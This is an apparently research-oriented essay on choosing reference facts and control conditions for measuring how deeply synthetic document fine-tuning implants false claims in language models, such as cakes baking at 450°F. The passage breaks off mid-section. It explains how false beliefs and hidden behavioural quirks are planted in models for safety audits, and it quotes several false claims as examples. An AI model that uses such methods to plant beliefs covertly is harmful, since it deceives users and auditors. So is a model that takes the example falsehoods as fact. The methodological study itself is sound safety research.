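# Choosing reference facts and control conditions for measuring how deeply a claim has been implanted in a language model

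## What implant depth is and why it needs a comparison

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It learns most of its factual knowledge by making such predictions over an enormous collection of documents, and further training can add more, true or false. For example, if researchers train a finished model on thousands of documents in which professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F, the model starts to recommend 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. Implant depth is the extent to which such an added claim works like the model's ordinary knowledge, both in what the model writes and in its internal state. Because the definition refers to ordinary knowledge, measuring depth requires comparing the implanted claim with something else, and much of the difficulty lies in choosing that comparison.

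Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) call the same quantity belief depth in *Believe It or Not*. They are interested in it because controlling what a model takes to be true could help with AI safety. Some researchers already implant claims to build test models with a quirk that auditors then try to discover. A claim is of little use for such purposes if the model recites it on request but drops it when the conversation gets difficult.

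### Pretraining, fine-tuning and the knowledge cutoff

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe pretraining, the first stage of training. The training procedure gives the model the opening of a passage, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After many repetitions, a model given "New Orleans is in" assigns a high probability to "Louisiana" and a very low one to "aardvark". The model learns the location of New Orleans from many passages, most of which are about something else, rather than from a record that someone entered.

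The collection of documents stops at some date, the knowledge cutoff, and pretraining leaves the model with no information about later events.

Fine-tuning is further training of the pretrained model, usually on far less material. The best-known kind turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. The model writes several answers to a prompt, people rate them, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more probable. Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) is closer in form to pretraining, since the model again predicts the next token of whole documents. But another language model writes these documents for this training, and all of them treat the chosen claim as true.

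### How SDF implants a claim

Slocum and colleagues adapted their procedure from earlier work by Rowan Wang and others at Anthropic. It begins with a universe context, a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the claim holds. In the world of the cake claim, which concerns oven temperature, professional bakers also use frozen butter and add olive oil, vinegar, boiling water and a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract to their batters. Such detail can settle questions that the claim alone leaves open before anyone writes a document. For example, another claim in the study is that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square, which leaves open whether the Earth's year changes length or some mechanism preserves it.

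A language model (Claude 3.5 Haiku in most experiments) then proposes types of document, such as academic papers, news articles and textbooks, comes up with ideas for specific documents of each type, and writes them in full. Finally, it critiques and revises each document. One round of revision raised the scores of the implanted claims, but a second left them about the same or slightly lower. Revision helped most when it made the documents agree with the universe context and state the claim directly. Making them more realistic helped much less. For one claim, the process produces 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or 20 million tokens in total, and costs roughly $80.

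A model trained on these documents alone brings up the claim where it does not belong. In one example, a user asks how the US Food and Drug Administration evaluates drugs for rare neurological diseases, and the model mentions Relyvrio, the drug in its implanted claim. To reduce such mentions, Slocum and colleagues put a short tag at the start of every document and mask it, so that training ignores the model's predictions of the tag itself. The model learns to write such documents after the tag, which makes it less likely to mention their content without it. Slocum and colleagues also mix 40,000 ordinary web pages into the training data. These two changes considerably reduce the unprompted mentions but do not eliminate them.

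In most experiments, Slocum and colleagues apply this training to Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a chat model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. They use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original parameters and trains a much smaller set of added ones. Each trained copy normally receives one claim. The main experiments use 24 false claims, ranging from credible news to violations of basic physics, and the cake claim is among the least plausible.

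### The three parts of depth and their tests

Slocum and colleagues split depth into generality, robustness and internal representation.

Generality is the model's use of the claim in tasks that only indirectly involve it. In the downstream tasks, the model writes something like code for a smart oven or a web page with a sample recipe, and the test is which temperature it uses. Questions about causal implications concern a direct consequence of the claim without mentioning the claim, such as the safety protocols for high temperatures in a commercial bakery kitchen. Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations from stated assumptions, are less directly related to the claim. For example, to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, a model has to consider how long ovens last, which depends on how hot they run.

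Robustness is how well the claim survives pressure. To test it, the experimenters ask the model open-ended questions about baking and add a challenge. In one challenge, they warn the model that it has just learned something false and tell it to answer "according to what you actually believe, not what you were taught". In another, the model reads a text that recommends 450°F and has to identify what is false in it. The third is a four-turn debate in which a second model, Claude 4 Sonnet, points out contradictions that the claim creates and argues that the claim is wrong.

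For both groups of tests, Claude 4 Sonnet also judges whether each answer agrees more with the implanted claim or with the truth it replaced. The belief rate is the share of answers, excluding ambiguous ones, that agree with the implanted claim.

Internal representation concerns the model's activations, the numbers it computes while it processes a text. A truth probe is a simple classifier that takes these activations and labels a statement "true" or "false". Slocum and colleagues trained theirs on 200 statements that put an entity, such as a Colombian airline, in a right or wrong category, then applied it to statements about the implanted topic. The cake claim passes when the probe labels the 450°F answer true and the 350°F answer false. Their summary for Anthropic's Alignment Science blog takes this error as a sign that the model really holds the claim. They also ran a stricter version,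 the adversarial probe, whose training set includes implanted claims with their correct labels.

A model can show one of the three parts without the others, so all three need testing. Slocum and colleagues describe a model with the implanted gravity claim that applied the inverse cube law when solving physics problems but identified the same law as false when criticising a text. Models given a false claim only in their instructions, without training, also use it readily in related tasks but often abandon it when challenged. The cake claim held up better in at least one long trial. Qwen3-32B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, noted that 350°F is the common advice but still settled on 450°F after nearly a thousand tokens of reasoning.

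### What "belief" means here

Here, a model believes a claim if it behaves consistently as if the claim were true, across different tasks and when challenged. Belief in this sense implies neither consciousness nor understanding. Two philosophical papers that Slocum and colleagues draw on explain why even this limited use of the word needs some care.

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, question whether a language model has beliefs that can be edited. A model trained on the writing of millions of people may be closer to a simulator of authors than to a single author. If so, it has no single view about cakes, only the views of whichever character the context evokes, and an implanted claim might attach to some characters and miss others. Training for truthful answers pushes a model toward one more or less coherent outlook, but nobody knows how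 far. When an edited claim fails to carry over to a new context, there are at least three possible explanations: the editing method was poor, the model cannot keep any of its beliefs consistent, or the model is imitating its training text, which does not require it to be consistent. Comparison with other facts helps somewhat in telling these apart. If a model also contradicts itself about facts that appeared thousands of times in its pretraining data, its inconsistency about oven temperatures is weak evidence about SDF.

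Hase and colleagues raise a second difficulty that affects how to interpret a belief rate. A model can express 80% confidence in two ways. It can give the answer "450°F" a probability of 80%, or it can write "450°F, I am 80% sure" with a probability near 100%. Researchers do not know which reflects the model's actual degree of confidence, if it has one. An 80% belief rate is a third quantity, the share of answers across a set of questions that agree with the claim. It could come from a model that moderately supports the claim on every question, or from one that always asserts it on four questions in five and always gives the true answer on the fifth.

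Herrmann and Levinstein are more optimistic that language models can have beliefs, but they ask for stronger evidence. They reject some critics' claim that a system that only predicts sequences cannot believe anything, because a training goal does not determine how a system meets it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans track the truth in many domains. For Herrmann and Levinstein, an internal representation counts as a belief to the degree that it meets four requirements: it should be accurate on matters where we expect the model to be right, coherent across rephrasings and logical combinations, uniform across subjects, and used by the model to produce its output. They leave open the possibility that current models have no such representations, in which case talk of belief would be of little use.

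Their caution about probes applies to implant depth because many properties coincide with truth on any convenient set of test statements, such as being true and easy to verify online, or being true and widely believed in the West. In earlier work, they tested probes that scored above 80% on common facts. When they added negated sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. A probe may therefore label the cake claim true because its activations resemble those of textbook statements. The 40,000 synthetic documents, which include textbooks, could produce that resemblance regardless of their other effects.

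### Why a raw score settles nothing

Suppose that after the four-turn debate, 80% of a model's scored answers still put cakes at 450°F. Interpreting that score requires a comparison, such as how often the model defends an ordinary fact, that water freezes at 0°C, against the same opponent. If it defends the freezing point in 82% of its answers, the cake claim is about as firm as ordinary knowledge and the debate is a hard test. If it defends the freezing point in 99%, the opponent dislodges the cake claim twenty times as often as the freezing point.

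Real figures of this size are just as hard to interpret. One claim in Slocum and colleagues' study is that programmers commonly write "ignore below" in their code and that most reviewers skip whatever follows. It reached 80% on open-ended questions after the full 40,000 documents. Claims in the same class scored poorly on a harder test, in which the model reads the true and the false universe context together and decides which is more likely. Without knowing how a well-established fact would score on either test, we can't tell whether these claims are deep or shallow.

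The clearest case is an experiment in which Slocum and colleagues gave models with implanted claims a fictional web search tool that returned the true universe context. Belief in the implanted claims dropped substantially, which on its own would suggest that the claims were shallowly implanted. They then ran the reverse test, giving the unmodified model, which knew the truth from pretraining, search results with the false universe context. For most types of claim, its belief in the truth dropped about as much. The drop thus seems to come from a general readiness to accept authoritative documents and to have little to do with how the model acquired the claim.

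A raw score can also overstate how deeply a claim was implanted. For claims about events after the knowledge cutoff, the unmodified model often chose the false version. The experimenters had picked surprising true events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, so a model that had to guess was more likely to answer that the event never happened. A high belief rate after SDF therefore partly reflects what the model would have guessed anyway.

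### Reference facts and control conditions

Two different kinds of comparison answer these problems, and it is easy to offer one where the other is needed.

A reference fact is a statement whose score on the depth tests is the standard for judging the implanted claim. For the cake claim, it might be a kitchen fact the model learned in pretraining, such as that yeast makes bread rise. The researcher asks the model matching questions about yeast, with matching warnings and an equally persistent opponent, and sees how firmly the model maintains that fact. A control condition is a model or training run that differs from the implanted one in a chosen way, so that a difference in score can be attributed to that change. The simplest control is the unmodified Llama, asked the same questions about cakes.

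In symbols, let *s*(*c*, *m*) be the share of scored answers in which model *m* agrees with claim *c* on some test. Then:

- *s*(cake, implanted) − *s*(cake, unmodified) is the change that the training produced.
- *s*(yeast, implanted) − *s*(cake, implanted) is the distance that remains between the implanted claim and ordinary knowledge.

Suppose a model scores 5% on cakes before training, 80% on cakes after it, and 98% on yeast. The gain of 75 percentage points shows that SDF works, but not whether the result resembles knowledge from pretraining. The remaining 18-point gap between cakes and yeast measures that resemblance. The cause of the gap is unclear, because yeast and cake temperatures differ in many ways besides how the model learned about them.

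Other controls test other explanations, such as that a model with an implanted claim is merely playing along. Slocum and colleagues instructed the unmodified Llama to pretend that the false claims were true. It scored well on direct questions, but its scores fell sharply when it was also told to scrutinise its own reasoning. In scenarios where a wrong answer would do real harm, the pretending model also abandoned subtle technical falsehoods and false recent events much more readily than the SDF models did. This is good evidence that the SDF models were not simply pretending to believe those claims. It does not show that they held the claims as firmly as ordinary knowledge, because the experiment did not test a reference fact under the same conditions.

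A single statement can serve as both the reference fact and the control condition. Researchers can teach a model something true that it did not know, using the same kind and number of documents as they used for the implanted claim. They can then compare how firmly the model holds the two claims, with the method of teaching held constant.

All these comparisons are meant to test whether the way a model learned a claim, by itself, changes how firmly the model holds it. The ideal experiment would use one claim and two copies of a model. One copy would learn the claim in pretraining, from a collection of documents edited to give 450°F as the baking temperature for cakes throughout, and the other would learn it afterwards through SDF. Both would then take the same tests. Slocum and colleagues name pretraining on an edited collection as the ideal that belief editing should approach, but pretraining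 a 70-billion-parameter model afresh for every claim would cost vastly more than fine-tuning it.

Researchers therefore have to use substitutes, in which the claim's history is confounded with other factors. The cake claim is false, and many recipes in the model's training data contradict it. The model gave it a low probability from the start. It appeared late in training, in a concentrated batch of documents generated by a single model, and the synthetic documents in this study use words of surprise far more often than ordinary web text does. The fact about yeast differs on every one of these points. A gap between the two scores could come from any of them, so a reference fact or control condition is useful to the extent that it removes some of these differences while leaving the method of learning unchanged.

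## Facts learned in pretraining as the reference

The fact that yeast makes bread rise is a misleading reference for the cake claim, though it is the obvious one. Suppose a model with the implanted claim defends the yeast fact in 95% of its scored answers and the 450°F oven in 80%. The 15-point gap may not be due to SDF, because the two statements differ in at least five ways besides how the model learned them.

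### What the gap contains

A model can't check a statement against the world, so truth affects its answers only through the other text it has learned from. The fact about yeast fits with what the model has learned about beer, fermentation and carbon dioxide. The claim about baking cake at 450°F conflicts with thousands of recipes and with what the model has learned about burnt sugar. When Claude 4 Sonnet argues against the cake claim, it can point to these real contradictions, but it would have to make some up to argue against the yeast fact. The same opponent with the same instructions therefore challenges the yeast fact less strongly.

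True claims usually have higher prior plausibility than false ones, but not always. A model could easily accept the false claim in Slocum and colleagues' study that the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down an offer from the LIV Golf tour in 2022. Many true events seem unlikely to a model that wasn't trained on text about them. The probability that the unmodified model assigns to a claim roughly measures the claim's prior plausibility.

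The yeast fact and the cake claim also differ in exposure, topic and wording. A model may know more about fermentation than about oven settings. "Yeast" is a one-word answer, while the cake claim comes with further details about frozen butter, vinegar and vanilla for the judge to match or miss. Familiar phrasing may also help a statement on its own. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) describes a "relative frequency bias" in questions about whether one statement follows from another. A model with this bias answers yes when the second statement, ignoring names, describes a more common kind of event than the first. If something similar happens when a model looks for errors in a text, the familiar sentence about yeast has an advantage unrelated to depth.

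With *s*(*c*, *m*) again standing for the share of scored answers in which model *m* agrees with claim *c*, the gap is a sum of six effects:

*s*(yeast, implanted) − *s*(cake, implanted) = route + truth + plausibility + exposure + topic + wording

Each term on the right is the number of points by which the score would change if only that factor changed. The researcher wants to isolate the route term, which is the effect of pretraining as opposed to SDF. With one measured number and six unknowns, a 15-point gap could occur with a large route effect, none, or a negative one, in which SDF implants claims more firmly than pretraining but the falsity of the SDF claims hides the difference.

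### Four cells and a worked example

A statement can be true or false, and the model can have learned it in pretraining or afterwards. Testing more of these combinations makes it easier to separate the summed effects. The scores in this table are invented.

| | Learned in pretraining | Taught afterwards by SDF |
|---|---|---|
| True | Yeast makes bread rise: 0.95 | An event after the knowledge cutoff: 0.90 |
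| False | A misconception that the model really holds: not measured | Cakes bake at 450°F: 0.80 |

The yeast comparison runs diagonally across the table, from the top left to the bottom right, and so changes both things at once. With the taught-true control in the top right cell, the researcher can make the same journey in two steps:

0.95 − 0.80 = (0.95 − 0.90) + (0.90 − 0.80) = 0.05 + 0.10

The first step compares true claims that the model learned in different ways, and shows a drop of 0.05. The second replaces true claims with false ones taught the same way, and shows a further drop of 0.10. In this example, two thirds of the apparent weakness of SDF comes from the researcher's choice to implant false claims.

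The second figure combines the effects of truth and plausibility. Separating them would require false claims that the unmodified model rates as likely as the true ones. The first figure may also mix several effects, because it measures the route alone only if the statements in the top row match in exposure, topic and wording. A kitchen fact and a political event rarely do, and a fact from pretraining has almost never had the same exposure as one from SDF.

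In their adversarial probe experiment, Slocum and colleagues covered three of the four combinations of true or false claims that were either implanted or learned in pretraining. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in one smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 subjects on which they had taught the model nothing. For each of the 60 subjects, they trained the probe on the other 59 and tested it on the one left out. They included the true implanted claims to stop the probe from simply learning to recognise synthetic training data. The design has no falsehoods from pretraining, so it can't show whether the probe would treat a misconception learned in pretraining like an implanted one.

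### When the effects don't add up

The worked example measured the effect of the route on true claims and the effect of falsity on taught claims. Adding them is safe only if each effect has about the same size in the other half of the table. The missing cell would test this. If misconceptions from pretraining scored 0.85, the route would cost 0.05 for false claims as well, and the split would hold. If they scored 0.70, SDF would beat pretraining by 0.10 on false claims while losing by 0.05 on true ones. There would then be no single route effect to report. The interaction, which is the difference between the two route effects, would be

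(0.95 − 0.90) − (0.70 − 0.80) = 0.15

and so as large as the gap that the researcher set out to explain.

Slocum and colleagues' own data contain good evidence of at least one interaction. The variety of documents matters more when a claim is implausible. They kept the number of training steps constant and reduced the number of different documents, so the model read each one more often. This made little difference to the scores for the more plausible claims. For the "ignore below" claim, however, cutting the number of documents from 40,000 to 2,000 lowered belief on open-ended questions from 80% to 50%. An "exposure effect" measured on plausible claims would therefore be the wrong number to subtract for the cake claim.

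The share of the gap attributed to the route also depends on the scale. Scores can't exceed 1, so differences shrink near the top, and a fall from 0.95 to 0.90 may be more serious than it looks. In odds, a score of 0.95 means 19 answers in favour of the claim for each one against, 0.90 means 9 to 1, and 0.80 means 4 to 1. Changing the route therefore cuts the odds by a factor of 2.1, and changing truth and plausibility cuts them by a factor of 2.25. With these three invented scores, the route accounts for a third of the gap in points but almost half of it in log-odds. Neither scale is the correct one, so a conclusion that holds on only one of them is weak. Publishing all the cell scores lets readers do both calculations.

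### How much exposure a fact gets

Exposure is the hardest of these differences to remove. The 20 million tokens of SDF come together at the very end of training, when half of the documents the model sees are about the claim. If the same text were spread through a pretraining collection of 1.5 trillion tokens, it would make up one token in 75,000.

Differences in exposure can bias the comparison in either direction. Yeast and bread probably appear together in an enormous number of documents, which would make SDF look worse than it is. An obscure truth that appears in a few hundred documents has had far less exposure than the cake claim, so comparing those two makes SDF look better than it is. The researcher doesn't know which case applies without counting the documents that mention each fact.

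In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) compared models' accuracy on trivia questions with the number of relevant pretraining documents. For a question such as where Dante was born, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They did this for 2.1 terabytes of text in about three weeks, using a program that recognises names of people, places and things. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 relevant documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

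People who had the relevant text in front of them did best on the questions with few relevant documents, which suggests that rare facts aren't inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also tested the cause directly. They sampled questions at every level of frequency, deleted all the relevant documents (about 30% of the collection), and trained a new model with 4.8 billion parameters on the rest. It did much worse than a model trained on everything on questions that originally had many relevant documents, while both models did badly on questions that originally had few. The new model also had 30% fewer training steps, which may explain a little of the loss, but not why the loss was concentrated on the common facts.

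How often rival answers appear with the subject in pretraining also matters. Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, tested models with up to 6 billion parameters on sentences with the last word missing, such as "The capital of Canada is". They counted how many pretraining documents contained both the subject and each possible answer. When they restricted the options to answers of the right kind, picking the option with the highest count was correct about 60% of the time, as often as their largest model, GPT-J. In 38% of GPT-J's mistakes, the wrong answer had a higher count than the right one. For example, GPT-J named Google as the owner of Bell Labs. Bell Labs appears with Google in 5,167 documents and with its true owner, Nokia, in 1,744.

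That share rose from 0% for the answers most strongly tied to their subject to 95% for the rarest. Part of this rise is automatic, because no answer can outnumber the one with the highest count, while almost any answer outnumbers a very rare one. Fine-tuning did not remove the pattern, which is more useful to know for implant depth. The models also had trouble learning facts that were rare in pretraining, even when the fine-tuning data stated them outright. Kang and Choi fine-tuned on short template sentences rather than thousands of varied documents, so SDF may well do better. Still, the result suggests counting both how much text supports each statement and how much supports its rival. The rival's count is close to zero for yeast, but for the cake claim it includes every recipe that gives 350°F.

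### Spacing and recency

Totals don't show when a fact appeared during training. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) controlled this timing in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They took partly trained versions of OLMo, an open model whose training data and intermediate states are public, and resumed pretraining with invented passages mixed in. One passage describes the fortieth government of Mars, under a leader called Zorgon. Some passages appeared once, and others appeared ten times, 100 training steps apart, either word for word or in a new paraphrase each time. Each step contained 2,048 text sequences, so the model trained on about 200,000 other sequences between appearances.

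Chang and colleagues tracked the probability that the model gave to the key words of 1,800 test sentences. Some repeated a sentence from a passage, some paraphrased one, and some required combining several sentences from the passage. The probability jumped each time the passage appeared in training, then sank as training moved on to other text. The model built up its knowledge because the passage appeared again before the previous gain had disappeared. Identical copies of the passage produced larger jumps than paraphrases but also faster forgetting, and the two had reached similar levels by the end of the measurement. The test sentences that required combining several sentences gained the least and, in most conditions, faded most slowly.

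The share of the gain that remained fell by the same amount with each tenfold increase in the number of further training steps. If a fact appears too rarely, the gain from one encounter disappears before the next, so the gains never accumulate, however long training lasts. Chang and colleagues call the longest interval that still allows learning the learnability threshold. They estimate it by extending the fitted forgetting curve and caution that the true threshold probably varies from fact to fact.

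Researchers test the cake claim straight after its last appearance in training, when Chang and colleagues' curves suggest the effect of that appearance is near its peak. In contrast, the model has retained the facts about yeast through the rest of pretraining and all the chat training that followed. Batch size may make the difference larger. When Chang and colleagues cut the batch from 2,048 sequences to 128, each appearance had a larger immediate effect but the model forgot faster. Slocum and colleagues typically train on batches of eight documents. They also train only a small set of added parameters, so OLMo's forgetting rates don't carry over directly. A fairer test would be to train the implanted model on ordinary text for a while before comparing its scores on cakes and yeast.

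OLMo's immediate gain from a passage was about the same after 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens of pretraining, so appearing late in pretraining is not in itself an advantage or a handicap for a fact. The effect of timing came from the training that followed the passage.

The variety of texts that state a fact also affects how deeply a model learns it. Zhang, Li and Wu argue in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* that fine-tuning on a small amount of text tends to teach a model which words appear together instead of the fact that connects them. Slocum and colleagues found something compatible with this when they trained on 40,000 texts and varied the number of different prompts used to generate them. More variety hardly changed the answers to direct questions, but it greatly improved scores on tasks that only indirectly involve the claim. Two facts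 that appear equally often in the pretraining data can therefore differ in depth if one appears in textbooks, recipes and forum posts and the other in copies of one article.

### How far the older numbers still apply

These studies of frequency used models that are small or old by current standards, so their percentages are a poor guide to current models. The link between frequency and knowledge has held up in the stronger models tested so far. *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?* (2024) asked models for the identifier codes that formal catalogues give to concepts. Models were more accurate when the code and its concept appeared together on more web pages. Pythia-12B and Gemini 1.5 Flash tended to replace the right code with a common one, but GPT-3.5 did so at most marginally, and GPT-4 did not. Kang and Choi likewise found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 recall common facts better than rare ones, although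 they had to use counts from a text collection that those models were not trained on. It therefore seems reasonable to expect a strong model to know common facts better, but not to expect it to make GPT-J's kind of mistake 38% of the time.

More recent work gives better figures for SDF. Slocum and colleagues trained on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents and found that belief usually emerges between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. Beyond that, more documents mainly help with implausible claims and harder tests. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) uses 10,000 documents for each of its 25 SDF models, a quarter of the earlier 40,000. A researcher can therefore match exposure either by choosing more common reference facts or by using fewer documents for the implanted claim.

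### How to match a reference fact

Matching begins with listing candidate facts on the same subject and counting how often each appears in a large open collection of text. An open collection is needed because Meta has not published the pretraining data of Llama 3.3. Kandpal and colleagues ranked trivia questions by their document counts in each of five collections, and the rank correlations between collections ranged from 0.87 to 0.97, where 1 would mean the same order. A fact that is common in one collection is thus almost always common in another. The absolute counts depend on the size of the collection and are less reliable.

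The count should cover documents that contain both halves of the fact. For questions whose two halves appeared together fewer than five times, counting only one half no longer predicted whether models knew the answer. Counting documents with both halves still includes some irrelevant ones. When Kandpal and colleagues read one document for each of 300 questions, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and a further 27% contained some of it. If the 33% figure also held for kitchen facts, a reference would need a count of about 120,000 to match 40,000 synthetic documents that all state the claim. Few of the trivia facts would qualify, since most have counts between 100 and 100,000. A dose of 10,000 synthetic documents corresponds to a count of about 30,000, which is much easier to find. Reading a sample of documents for each candidate is better than applying the 33% figure, because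 names like Dante and Florence are more distinctive than words like "yeast" and "rise". The match remains approximate, because a web page may state a fact in half a sentence while a synthetic document discusses it for 500 tokens.

The next step is to check how well the model knows each candidate fact. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) sort facts into four grades by asking the same question repeatedly, each time preceded by different worked examples. A fact is highly known if the model's most likely answer is always right, and maybe known if it is right only sometimes. It is weakly known if the most likely answer is never right but randomly sampled answers sometimes are, and unknown if sampled answers are never right either. The same procedure can grade the cake claim after SDF, with 450°F counting as the right answer.

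But matching on these grades changes the question, because a grade, unlike an exposure count, is partly a result of how well the model learned the fact. If SDF teaches claims poorly, some of that failure shows up as a low grade, and comparing the claim only with equally low-graded facts hides it. The narrower comparison that remains is how two statements that the model recalls equally well hold up in a debate or in related tasks. That is useful, but a researcher who wants the total effect of teaching a claim through SDF rather than pretraining should match on exposure counts and report the grades separately.

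The questions also need to match. If half the cake questions are multiple choice and the rest ask for a recipe, the yeast questions should have the same mix and call for answers of similar length. Probes should also be compared on the same format. Slocum and colleagues applied their truth probe to both multiple-choice answers and chat-style statements. In the chat format, even the unmodified model often appeared to favour the false claims, possibly because the probe did not transfer well to that format. A cake score from one format and a yeast score from the other would therefore differ because of the format alone.

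Every reference fact also needs a rival claim, because the belief rate counts answers for one version against another. The rival should be a detailed false account from the same pipeline as the cake documents. It should also be plausible. The fact that yeast makes bread rise would look very secure against an absurd rival, so a false account crediting a mineral in the flour would be a more serious test. No invented rival, however, can have the support that 350°F has from real recipes, so the choice of rival can't remove this part of the difference.

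Using the truth that the implanted claim replaced as the reference almost completely removes differences of topic and wording. The researcher asks the unmodified model the cake questions, counts the answers that favour 350°F, and compares that score with the implanted model's support for 450°F. Both models get the same questions and the same judge. Slocum and colleagues made this kind of comparison in a pair of web search tests, in which each model read search results that contradicted what it had learned. For the debate, the unmodified model's opponent would have to argue for 450°F. Three of the five confounds remain, because the two claims still differ in truth, plausibility and exposure.

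### Checking that the model still holds the reference

SDF can weaken the reference fact too. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, used SDF to give chat models hidden behavioural quirks and then asked the models whether various people, companies and products were real. Before training, Qwen3-14B assigned a 3% probability to the Tyrell Corporation, a company from the film *Blade Runner*, being real. After training on documents unrelated to the company, it assigned 53%. The average probability that a truth probe gave to the existence of real people and things fell from 76% to 60%.

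These tests concern whether things exist, not how bread rises, and the usual precautions help. When Nutter and colleagues put a masked tag in front of each document, as Slocum and colleagues do, belief in fictional things fell from 51.7% to 25.7%, and belief in things that the researchers had made up fell from 58.8% to 27.7%. But a yardstick that moves during the experiment is a problem even if it moves only a little. If SDF makes the model less sure about yeast, the gap between yeast and cakes shrinks, and the cake claim looks deeper only because ordinary knowledge has become shallower. Asking the unmodified model about yeast as well reveals the problem, since

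*s*(yeast, unmodified) − *s*(yeast, implanted)

should be close to zero. If it isn't, the unmodified model's score is the better standard.

### Misconceptions as references

The empty cell in the table is for false statements that the model learned in pretraining. They would show how firmly a model holds a falsehood that no one implanted. Common misconceptions, such as the claim that people use only 10% of their brains, seem like natural candidates.

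Text that repeats a misconception often does so to correct it. Counting documents doesn't separate corrections from endorsements, and a capable chat model may have learned mainly that people wrongly believe the claim. Slocum and colleagues found a hint of this when they examined an adversarial probe with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into components that people can often interpret. One component responded to conspiracy theories and to popular but unsupported ideas, such as that nuclear bombs don't exist or that infrasound makes people ill. In the probe, this component counted against truth. This is only a hint, because the researchers interpreted the component by reading examples and had trained the probe specifically to catch implanted falsehoods. But it fits the idea that a model can store a statement as both widely repeated and false.

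Including such statements without checking that the model believes them would invalidate the comparison. If the model knows the brain claim is false and agrees with it only 10% of the time, it never held the misconception, and the cell should still be empty. Entering the 10% would make SDF appear to outperform pretraining by 70 points in the bottom row of the table.

Each misconception has to be verified on the model being studied; a list from another model is not enough. Another component in the same analysis responded to false statements about geography and history. In one of the chat excerpts that activated it, an assistant insists that Toronto is the capital of Canada. Llama's activations linked this error with falsehood, even though another system had stated it confidently.

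To verify that the model holds a misconception, the researcher asks about the subject in several ways without hinting at a trick question, and keeps the statement only if the model asserts it nearly every time. The misconception should also affect the model's answers in a related task. For the brain claim, the task could be to estimate how much harm an injury to a small part of the brain would do. The final scores have to come from new questions, because some statements will pass the first round by luck, and reusing the same questions would count that luck as depth.

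Kang and Choi's list of mistakes may be another source, since GPT-J's error about Bell Labs is also a falsehood that came out of pretraining. Many such errors are probably guesses. GPT-J had to choose from a limited set of answers, and when it placed Tim Mitchell's birth in London instead of Detroit, it may have picked a common birthplace. A guess should change when the researcher rewords the question or asks for a reason. An error that stays the same in both cases is a better candidate for the empty cell.

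The misconceptions that pass these checks will mostly be plausible errors that few people have corrected in writing. That makes them a poor match for the cake claim, which many cookbooks contradict. They are a fairer standard for similar implanted claims, such as the one in Slocum and colleagues' set that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air.

### Planting the claim in pretraining

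The cleanest reference would still be the cake claim itself, planted in a pretraining run. The researcher would then only have to match exposure, which they could set. Chang and colleagues' method could do this with relatively little compute, because it resumes from a partly trained model instead of starting again. However, that model has already been trained on many correct recipes, and editing the remaining ones doesn't undo that.

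Producing the documents takes few resources compared with the full post-training a chat model needs before anyone can test it. Nutter and colleagues point out that every change to the documents means repeating instruction tuning and reinforcement learning at production scale, which is why researchers usually apply SDF to a finished chat model instead.

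## True events after the cutoff, taught by the same fine-tuning

Teaching a model a new truth by SDF takes no more work than teaching it a falsehood, so researchers can make this comparison without changing pretraining. For a model whose pretraining data stop at the end of 2023, the fall of the Assad regime in December 2024 is as new as an invented claim. A researcher can write a universe context that describes the regime's fall, run it through the same pipeline as the cake claim, and use the event as a taught-true control.

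The fall of Assad is a much closer match for the cake claim than the fact about yeast is. The same language model generated the documents for both claims, in the same quantity, and the fine-tuned model was trained on them at the very end. If the model later gives up the cake claim more readily than the fall of Assad, the researcher can rule out synthetic style, recency and amount of exposure as explanations. The two claims still differ in topic and plausibility, and apparently in truth.

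### What truth can change

Once a researcher has matched everything else, whether an event after the cutoff really happened cannot affect the result, because the model has no independent information about it. Suppose the winning number in a lottery draw after the cutoff was 17. One copy of a model trains on 40,000 documents that report 17, and another trains on the same documents with 23 in its place. If one number is implanted more deeply, the reason must be a difference between the numbers themselves, such as how often each appears in ordinary text, or chance variation in training.

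The truth of a news event can matter indirectly, because real events after the cutoff develop from conditions the model has read about. A true account of Assad's fall fits what the model already knows about Syria's cities, armies and foreign allies, even in details nobody checked, whereas an invented account fits only as far as its writer was careful. True events therefore tend to be more consistent with the model's other knowledge, which should help them in a debate, as it helps the yeast fact. The model is also less likely to run into a conflicting fact when it makes a rough estimate that depends on the event.

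The documents may also differ, because a researcher can take the details of a true event from news reports but has to make up the details of a false one. The language model that writes the documents may also have been trained on reports of the true event, and real details may slip into documents that should report the opposite. Those details would weaken the false claim, since consistency with the universe context helped make documents effective in Slocum and colleagues' revision experiments.

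If taught truths score higher than taught falsehoods, the likely reason is that they fit better with what the model already knows or were taught with better documents. The difference is still worth measuring, because the falsehoods that researchers want to implant usually fit worse than truths do. But it does not show that the model can detect falsehood as such.

### Teaching each version to its own model

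A researcher can reduce these differences by using a single event and two copies of the model. Copy A learns the true version, *T*, in which the Assad regime falls. Copy B learns the false version, *F*, in which the uprising fails. Both take the same tests with the same judge, and each faces an opponent who argues for the other version. The topic is now identical, and so are the questions. The quantity to report is

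*s*(*T*, A) − *s*(*F*, B)

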